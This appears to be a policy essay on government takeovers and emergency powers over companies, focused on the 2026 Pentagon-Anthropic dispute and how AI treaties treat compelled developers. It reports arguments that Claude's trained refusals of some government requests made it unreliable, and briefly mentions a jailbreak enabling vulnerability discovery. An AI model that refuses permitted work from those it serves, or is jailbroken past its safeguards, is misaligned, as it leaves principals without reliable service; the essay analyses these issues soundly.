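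The ministry relied on section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, a general power to restrict particular transactions and legal relationships to protect security and public order. Parliament then added an express power of trusteeship to section 17 of the Energy Security Act. The ministry can use this power over a company that runs critical energy infrastructure if there is a concrete danger that the company will otherwise stop doing its job and supply will suffer. Each trusteeship lasts up to six months, and the ministry can renew it. In June the ministry moved its trusteeship of Gazprom Germania to this firmer legal basis.

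Russia retaliated in May 2022 by cutting off Gazprom Germania's gas, much as China later restricted Nexperia's exports. The company had to buy replacement gas at far higher prices and survived on loans from the state development bank. In November, a little over seven months after the state trusteeship began, the government took full ownership of the company, by then renamed SEFE, by cutting the old owners' capital to zero and taking all the new shares. An AI developer might also go from trusteeship to state ownership, since training frontier models is expensive and customers or investors may leave once officials take over.

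On 16 September 2022 the ministry put two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the same agency, this time under section 17 from the start. The subsidiaries held stakes in three refineries and about 12 percent of Germany's refining capacity. The refineries were at risk because banks, insurers and suppliers no longer wanted to deal with a Russian owner. Rosneft sued, and in March 2023 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the trusteeship. The government considered expropriation in 2024 but held off after Rosneft said it would look for a buyer. The ministry kept renewing the trusteeship, most recently for six months in September 2025. By then this temporary control had lasted three years, long enough to matter for a treaty's coverage.

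### Russia's temporary administration of foreign-owned companies

On 25 April 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed Decree 302, which allows "temporary administration" of property linked to countries that Russia considers unfriendly. A threat to Russia's security or to Russian property abroad is enough to trigger it. The federal property agency, Rosimushchestvo, usually acts as administrator. It has all the owner's powers except selling the property, and only the president can end its administration.

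The decree took effect at once, and its annex listed the Russian power companies owned by Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. New chief executives took over within days. In July Putin added the Russian businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg. The new head of Danone's Russian business was a minister in the government of Chechnya and a relative of its ruler, Ramzan Kadyrov.

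Putin released Danone's Russian business from state control in March 2024 and Carlsberg's that December, so that each owner could sell to a Russian buyer. The Italian heating company Ariston got its Russian subsidiary back in March 2025, after eleven months. Fortum didn't recover its business and began arbitration against Russia.

Fortum and Danone removed their Russian businesses from their group accounts after the decrees, although they still owned the shares. Under international accounting rules, control depends on whether a parent company can direct the activities that most affect a subsidiary's results, and Fortum and Danone no longer could. Accountants therefore already use a test that can show a loss of control without a change in ownership, and auditors can check the result.

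### Comparing the takeovers

| Case | Legal basis | Trigger | From decision to effect | Who votes the shares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia, minister's order | Goods Availability Act | Fear that production and know-how would leave Europe | 5 days | The order did not affect votes | Suspended after 50 days |
| Nexperia, court measures | Dutch company law | Doubts about the company's management | 1 day for the chief executive, 6 for the shares, from the directors' request | Court-appointed administrator | In force; investors sought |
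| Gazprom Germania | Foreign Trade and Payments Act, then Energy Security Act | Unapproved change of owner and liquidation | Same day | Federal Network Agency | Nationalized after about seven months |
| Rosneft Deutschland | Energy Security Act | Danger to the refineries' operation | On publication | Federal Network Agency | Renewed repeatedly until at least September 2025 |
| Fortum, Danone and others in Russia | Decree 302 | Acts by "unfriendly" states | Same day | Usually Rosimushchestvo | Some sold, one returned, some not returned |

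Governments spend longer preparing a takeover than the time between decision and effect. Only the Dutch government has published the date of its decision in principle, and its officials had been discussing Nexperia's security problems with the company since late 2023. German and Russian officials presumably prepared for some time too. The formal date still matters most to a treaty partner, and in each case it left no time for consultation.

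None of these companies was a frontier AI developer, and no arms treaty depended on their status. All had foreign owners, which gave the host government a reason to distrust them and, in the Dutch and German cases, another government a reason to retaliate. A government that took over a domestic AI company would risk less foreign retaliation, but its courts and voters might resist more.

### Standing powers that could reach an AI developer

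France has the broadest of the powers discussed here. A law of August 2023 rewrote the requisition rules in its Defence Code. The cabinet can requisition any person, company, property or service needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to the population, the country's territory, its institutions or activities essential to the life of the nation. The government could order Mistral, the leading French AI developer, to run its models for the state, and order its engineers to help. The main limit is that officials can use the power only when they have no other adequate means available in time, and must end the requisition once they no longer need it.

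The British power lets ministers do more, but for a shorter time. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. The regulations can allow property to be requisitioned or confiscated, with or without compensation, so they could apply to a data centre. Ministers can make them only if existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

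No British government appears to have used Part 2. In April 2025, when ministers feared that British Steel's Chinese owner would let the company's blast furnaces go out, they instead recalled Parliament on a Saturday. Parliament passed a law that day allowing ministers to direct the company and, if necessary, take charge of its assets, while the owner kept its shares. A government with a large majority can pass such a law about as quickly as it can use powers it already has.

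The European Union's power is much weaker. Its Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024 has applied since May 2026. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, can declare an emergency if a crisis seriously disrupts free movement or essential supply chains. The European Commission can then ask companies to prioritise orders for goods or services on a crisis list, which could in principle include computing services. A company can refuse if it gives reasons, and the Commission cannot take over its management or its data centre. Only a national government could therefore impose a takeover on a European AI developer.

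## 2023 to 2026: the United States applies emergency powers to AI companies

In 2023 the US government used the Defense Production Act to require frontier developers to report on their work. In 2026 it threatened to use the Act's stronger powers against one of them, Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for two purposes. The government did not carry out the threat. It used its power as a customer instead, and two courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful.

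### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security. The reports had to cover:

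- the company's current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from intruders;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, a model was reportable if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. As far as outsiders could tell, no model on the market had reached 10²⁶. A cluster was reportable if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed it would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶, so the government would usually learn of a cluster before anyone had trained a reportable model on it.

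The order relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the president demand information he needs to administer the Act. Commerce had long used this power to survey industries such as shipbuilding. The duty to disclose safety tests began in January 2024 (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

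The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called parts of the order a significant overreach. It argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages and production crises, and that the Act's definition of national defence was too narrow to support regulating AI. The objection has some merit, because the government was not short of AI models in 2023 and was not trying to buy any. It is weaker against a reporting requirement than it would be against a licensing requirement, because a company that had filed its report could still train and sell any model it liked. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

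President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the reporting duty, because Congress had never written it into law. Rozenshtein points out that the precedent still made it harder for Anthropic to argue a year later that the Act does not cover AI at all, although a power to ask for information is weak evidence of a power to compel work.

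### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's deadline

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and the military began using the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

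The dispute then moved quickly:

- **January 2026.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum. It gave the department 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts, which would have removed both limits.
- **24 February.** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Oran (2026), in *Anthropic, ABD'nin güvenlik talimatı sonrası yeni yapay zeka modellerine erişimi askıya aldı*, Anthropic risked losing its government contracts if it refused. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act.
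- **27 February.** Anthropic had not given way. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. He gave the military six months to phase Claude out.
- **28 February.** OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work with the Pentagon.
- **3 March.** Hegseth issued the formal determination behind his announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.
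- **9 March.** Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

The Pentagon's main argument was that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Existing law and department policy already restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons, and "any lawful use" would have left those restrictions in place. The Pentagon also had a practical worry, because a commander who relies on a system during an operation needs to know that its maker won't disable it. An Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas mission. This alarmed the department and the contractor that provided the software, and made them doubt whether it would keep working, according to the court opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

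Anthropic replied that the Pentagon had accepted both limits when it signed the contract, and that they had not affected any government mission. The company also had a record of helping national security. By its own account, it was the first frontier developer to work on classified networks, and it had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have let the contract end and bought from a competitor.

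The Pentagon's worry about reliability is a good reason to change suppliers, but a much weaker one for Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, which forbade military contractors and suppliers to do any business with Anthropic, even unconnected with the government. Amazon and Google are large Pentagon contractors and also supply the computing that Anthropic runs on (Endrias and Rozenshtein 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*), so the ban, taken literally, could have shut the company down.

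They also thought the government had contradicted itself by treating Claude, within one week, as so important that it might compel Anthropic to supply it and then as too dangerous to buy. The two positions conflict less than this suggests, since an army may badly need a component and still not trust its maker. The six-month phase-out is harder to reconcile with the claim that Claude was too dangerous to buy. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

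OpenAI's contract also complicates the Pentagon's case. OpenAI said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If those limits bind the Pentagon, it punished one company for terms it accepted from another. But some of the published wording ties the limits to existing law and to department policies that the government can change. If the Pentagon controls the limits in this way, it could reasonably treat OpenAI differently from a supplier whose limits it does not control.

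The Pentagon and Anthropic describe Anthropic's limits differently. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These categories are far broader than the two uses Anthropic says it refused.

### Two designations and two rulings

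Hegseth had acted under two procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Usual procedure | Inside the Pentagon, without notice to the company | Notice to the company and a chance to respond |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
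| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in early December | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Congress passed both statutes with foreign suppliers such as the Chinese company Huawei in mind. Before 2026, the only publicly reported use of either statute was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

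In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 did not authorise the first designation. She also held that the designation violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. The ruling was close to what Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted in March. They expected the designation to fail in court, but they had assumed that Hegseth was relying on section 3252 alone.

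The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused some requests from government users. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system that depended on Claude might "fail to engage".

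Much of the case concerned the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the word should share the hostile sense of the verbs before it, and Hegseth had not found that the company acted with malice. The majority held that the statute required no such finding. The wording partly supports the majority, because "maliciously" qualifies only one verb in the list. But every example in the list describes interference with a customer's system, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract that the customer signed.

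The judges also rejected the free-speech claim. They thought Hegseth made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the ruling meant a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the majority for relying on what Anthropic could do in theory. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and might send updates. The firm asks whether, by the same reasoning, a cloud provider would become a security risk if it warned a customer that it would cut off service for non-payment.

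The second ruling matters more for defence contractors, who may have to find and report any use of Claude in their government work, and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order as active despite the injunction in California.

Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. A week later, seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the petition, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s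 Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the petition by early December.

### Priority access

Hegseth never wrote out the order he threatened to issue under the Defense Production Act, so lawyers had to work out what it might have required. Rozenshtein drew on two other specialists: James Baker, a law professor at Syracuse University and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had already analysed how the Act applies to AI.

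The mildest demand would have been for priority, with Claude handling the Pentagon's requests before other customers'. The government's argument for this is simple, because it already uses this power for software and IT services. Rozenshtein regards that power as well established.

Anthropic would have had few arguments against a rated order and little reason to object to one. It was already selling Claude to the military, and serving one customer before another does not express an opinion that the First Amendment might protect. But the order would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because a company that receives one can normally insist on its usual terms of sale. The Pentagon would have received Claude faster, with both limits still in the contract.

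### Access without contractual limits

Hegseth more likely wanted the same model without the two restrictions. The government could argue that removing them would change the contract terms but not the product, since Claude's weights and abilities would stay the same. It could then use the Act in either of two ways.

The first is the priority power, combined with the power to make a company accept a contract. Anthropic could again insist on its usual terms unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise, so the government could remove this defence itself.

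The second route is the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Read literally, those words would let him set the terms on which the Pentagon uses Claude. Baker shows that presidents have hardly used the power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far the words extend.

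Anthropic's best reply is that the limits are part of the service it sells. It offers no customer a version of Claude without them, so the Pentagon would be demanding a new product. Baker notes that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can make companies accept contracts for products the companies do not normally make. He thinks the law's text does not give them that power. If Congress had meant to grant it, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

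The major questions doctrine would help Anthropic here. Under it, courts expect clear words from Congress before reading a statute to give the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise Trump's tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three justices, said the doctrine has no exception for emergency or national security statutes. He also counted it against the tariffs that they had no precedent, and an order that strips the conditions from a software contract could face the same objection.

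The doctrine would probably weaken the government's case less under the Defense Production Act. The tariff case concerned a power the statute did not mention, while Congress plainly wrote this Act to let presidents direct private companies. Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

To argue that removing the contract terms would leave the product unchanged, the government has to treat those terms as separate from the model. That is hard to reconcile with the later litigation in the D.C. Circuit, where the Pentagon won partly because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. If the model itself refuses a task, it will still refuse after the clause forbidding the task is deleted, and the Pentagon would have to demand a different model.

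### Forced retraining

The most demanding order would require Anthropic to train the refusals out of Claude. The government's best argument would be that retraining counts as a service, because the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item.

Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than like an existing one offered on new terms. Baker's objection is therefore stronger for retraining than for contract terms. Anthropic could also refuse under the ordinary rules for rated orders, unless Commerce directed otherwise. The major questions doctrine would also matter more, because the government would be using a few words in a definition to claim control over how a company designs its models.

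The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue such an order because he thought the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so the Pentagon would be in a stronger position than the FBI was, but judges might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts its product.

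Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model, as a newspaper does when it selects articles, and that the government would be forcing it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions by social media companies about what to show their users are protected speech. Several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms, and no settled rule covers model training. The argument is still much stronger here than against the removal of contract terms, which changes what the customer may do but not the model's answers.

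Bullock expected that a company which received a formal order would comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get. The Pentagon could start using Claude on new terms within hours, perhaps before a judge had read the papers. The demand to retrain Claude had the weakest legal basis and would also be the easiest to stop, because retraining would take longer and Anthropic might get a ruling before it had anything to deliver.

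### Threats that leave no formal record

Hegseth did not need to win any of these arguments if Anthropic gave in first. Baker writes, "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result. For example, an official could mention the Act in a meeting. The company's lawyers would weigh the chance of winning in court against the risk of prosecution and lost contracts, and the company would agree to amend its terms. The only resulting document would be an ordinary voluntary contract.

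If a treaty depended on formal acts, there would be none to record, and even the official and the company might disagree about what had happened. The official could sincerely call it a negotiation, and the company might prefer that description too, since customers and investors would not like to hear that it had given in.

By the time Hegseth met Amodei, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether these companies feared what Hegseth would do to a company that refused or simply wanted the business.

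Anthropic's refusal shows that a threat can fail, even with a three-day deadline. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which stands unless the full court reverses it, has probably made the next threat more credible. A company that refuses a contract term now knows that the Pentagon can exclude it from defence work without proving malice. The government may therefore have less need for the Defense Production Act.

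In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that officials had considered using the Act for a purpose unrelated to ordering goods. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and the administration wanted him back. According to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, wondered whether they could use the Act to pressure the board. The Act does not let the president choose a company's chief executive, but one unnamed official said the government could use it to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would have reduced the company's profits.

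The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Trump says he called into a board meeting to argue for it, so the pressure was real whether or not the Act played any part. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that a Pentagon official denied the conversations about the Act had taken place, and that a person familiar with the board's thinking said its members had not felt threatened. The report rests on three anonymous sources and does not establish whether anyone mentioned the Act to Nvidia. If someone did, a government would have used a law it never invoked to influence who ran the world's leading supplier of AI chips.

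### The two orders of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for early access to their most advanced models. The government would have exclusive access to a model for 30 days and would then decide with the developer which trusted partners could use it, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The president cannot enforce these provisions. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that does not introduce licensing.

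Ten days later the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a binding order to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government official told CNBC that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent the order himself. The order relied on export controls, which the United States had previously used for AI mainly to restrict chips and the tools for making them.

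Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that would let people use Fable 5 to find flaws in software. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon for months over contract terms, but it complied with the formal export order at once.

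No Title I order to a frontier developer was public by early December.

### The debate over a takeover

The dispute revived an older argument about whether the US government will take over the frontier developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that it will. In 2024 he predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought officials would not leave a decisive military technology to start-ups that could not protect it from Chinese spies.

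Events in 2026 partly supported this view. In May, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software flaws. Endrias and Rozenshtein described Hegseth's actions as close to the start of a partial nationalization, in which the government seizes the technology or, failing that, destroys the company as a warning to others. The term conveys how coercive the announcement was, but a designation pushes a company out of government work, which is nearly the opposite of taking it over. The government took no property and gained no say in how Anthropic was run.

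The rival forecast, called "soft nationalization", is that the government will gain control by smaller steps, such as inspections, officials stationed inside companies, approval of large training runs, limits on customers and board seats. It would take full ownership only as a last resort. Ownership would be very expensive, and several leading labs belong to larger companies such as Google, whose other products depend on them. American politicians also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI.

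Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November strengthened the argument about cost. The market valued the company at almost $2 trillion, over a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. A court deciding on compensation could now start from a public share price.

The events of 2026 fit the soft version better, since the government used voluntary access, a purchasing ban and an export order but did not take over any company. But the theory is hard to disprove. If an inspection counts as a step towards nationalization, so does almost any regulation, and a government could take many such steps without intending to run a lab. The theory would be more useful if it distinguished steps that give officials a say in what a company trains from those that only restrict what it sells.

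A third group doubts that a takeover would work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years on the technical side of a frontier lab. He argues that a lab's most valuable knowledge is in its researchers' heads, because training a leading model involves many judgements that nobody has written down. A few specialists can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Meta had offered researchers tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up when he wrote.

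He illustrates this with an imagined scenario. The government first obtains an existing model, which falls behind its competitors within a few months. It then obtains the newest model, which refuses some military tasks. When the government compels the lab to retrain the model, the work takes twice as long as usual and several senior researchers leave. Investors become nervous, so the government has to guarantee the lab's debts and asks for board seats in return. By the end, the government controls a company that no longer makes the best models.

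This thought experiment assumes that each step goes badly. Researchers might work harder in a war they supported, and they would have fewer places to go if the government put every American lab under the same restrictions. jhallard himself sees a larger weakness, which is that labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depended on 15 executives and a lot of software would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 researchers, so the government might get what it wanted by waiting.

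The objection also applies only to a government that wants better models. In a crisis lasting a few weeks, officials might be content with the existing model. If they wanted to stop a dangerous model from spreading, they could close the data centre without help from the people who had trained the model.

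## How AI agreements would treat a developer under government orders

No AI treaty in force could have classified Anthropic before or after it received the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. But by then governments had finished negotiating one treaty, and researchers had drafted others in full. These texts show what would happen to a developer's duties once a government started giving it orders.

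### Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence obliges its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limits on training and creates no international inspectors, so a government takeover of a developer would threaten it less than it would threaten an arms control treaty. Article 3 sets out how the convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, treats states and private companies.

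Under paragraph 1(a), a party must apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". According to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), a private person counts as a public authority while exercising official powers, and a company falls under 1(a) when an authority delegates its responsibilities to the company or directs it to act, including through an ordinary contract. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but a tribunal would probably consult it. On this reading, work done under a compulsion order would immediately fall under 1(a), without proof that the government controlled the company.

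Paragraph 1(b) covers all other private activity and gives governments much more freedom. A party must address the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can be administrative or even voluntary. It may change this declaration at any time.

The effect of a government order therefore depends on the country. Norway has promised to apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. An order would leave a Norwegian developer subject to the same principles as before, but it would bring a Ukrainian developer's work under the full principles for the first time.

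The other three paragraphs of Article 3 exclude activities from the convention. A hypothetical developer that does five kinds of work could be subject to every part of the article on the same day.

| What the developer does | Paragraph | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a chatbot to the public | 1(b) | The party addresses the risks in the way it has declared |
| Screens asylum applications on a ministry's orders | 1(a) | The convention applies in full |
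| Searches intercepted messages for a security agency | 2 | The party need not apply the convention, but must respect human rights law |
| Trains a new model that nobody can use yet | 3 | Outside the convention, unless testing could itself interfere with people's rights |
| Plans troop movements for the army | 4 | Outside the convention |

A single government order can put a developer into the convention's strictest category and also exempt the ordered work from the convention. If the convention had bound the United States in February 2026 and Hegseth had carried out his threat against Anthropic, the company would have been acting at the Pentagon's direction, as 1(a) describes. But its work would have been military planning, which paragraph 4 excludes, so the order would have removed even the light duties that previously applied to that work.

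### Security and defence exemptions

Paragraphs 2 and 4 look alike but work differently. Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but it may choose to. The European Commission (2025), in its proposal for the EU to join, summarized these activities as simply excluded. Whether they are excluded or optional would matter to a developer whose government had promised to apply the convention to its intelligence services.

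According to the explanatory report, the security exemption applies whatever type of entity does the work, but only "if and insofar" as the work relates to national security. The convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. The drafters took the defence exemption in paragraph 4 from the Council's founding statute, which excludes national defence from the organization's scope. The defence exemption has no "insofar" limit, no definition of defence and no condition about democratic institutions, although other international law still applies. A government that wanted as little scrutiny as possible would therefore describe its order as a defence matter.

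Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the convention's unclear scope because private companies develop and deploy so much AI. The criticism is fair, but because the convention classifies activities, it would work better after a change of control than a treaty that classified whole companies. If a government ordered a developer to analyse intercepted messages, the classification of the developer's public chatbot would not change. The weakness of this approach is that the government giving the order also describes its purpose.

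Other parties might never learn that the convention no longer covered an activity. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it does to carry out paragraph 1, but it does not have to report relying on paragraph 2 or 4. Each party's own independent bodies oversee compliance, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. By contrast, if a government changes its declaration on private companies, the Council's Secretary General immediately notifies the other parties.

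These features reflect the convention's origins. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiation within the Council of Europe affected how the treaty deals with public authorities and private actors. The Council was founded to protect human rights, so it had little reason to design rules for an army that takes over a data centre.

### Ratification by late 2026

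The convention was not in force in late October 2026. It had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Albania became the twenty-first on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). China had not signed. The United States signed in September 2024, four months before Trump returned to office, but had not ratified it.

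The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify. If they all did so in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which is an EU law rather than a treaty. The Act will therefore determine much of what the convention means in the EU.

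Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that people supply or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity". The exemption depends on how a system is used, so it covers a targeting system that a private contractor builds only for the army, but not a public chatbot run by a defence ministry. If the French government requisitioned Mistral under its Defence Code and kept selling Mistral's products to the public, the Act would still cover those products.

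The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrower than the convention's. The Act covers a system that its maker offers to both soldiers and civilians, though the army's own use of that system is exempt. According to the Act's introductory recitals, a system that begins in military use comes under the Act once it is used for something else, and whoever puts it to the new use must make it comply.

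Article 2(3) fits frontier models less well, because it exempts AI "systems" and does not mention the general-purpose models they are built on. The Act's research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions both, so the omission looks deliberate, or at least awkward for a government that wanted to rely on Article 2(3). The Act puts separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. An army could avoid these duties by keeping the model to itself, because they apply only to models that reach the market.

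### Draft treaties that bind governments' own projects

Some researchers have drafted treaties that would limit frontier AI training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

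A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Under Article IV, each government promises not to conduct a banned run itself and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" conduct one. If a government took over a developer, the first promise would cover the developer's runs instead of the second, and the limit would stay the same. Because the agreement covers governments' own projects, the parties would have no reason to argue about whether a compelled company had become a state actor.

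*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty whose first article is almost the same as MIRI's. The draft also binds both each party and everyone within its borders. The paper notes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a much fuller case that the danger is real than that a treaty is the best remedy.

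Under the MIRI draft, a government that seized a lab could not exempt it from the limits on training runs on its own. The coalition's technical body may authorize larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but the United States and China can each veto the exemption. If the US government took over a developer, it could not legally exceed the limits if China vetoed the exemption.

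The draft is less even-handed about inspection. Article VII lets the technical body adapt its methods to a site's national security sensitivity, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at the most sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A government that turned a commercial data centre into a military one could immediately ask for this lighter treatment. The limit on training would stay the same, but the other parties would be less able to check whether the government kept to it.

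The draft does include a response to a government that goes too far. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and verified to stay off. An army that needed its models running would then have a reason to let inspectors in, if it intended to comply with the agreement at all. Scher and colleagues list secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the main ways the agreement could fail.

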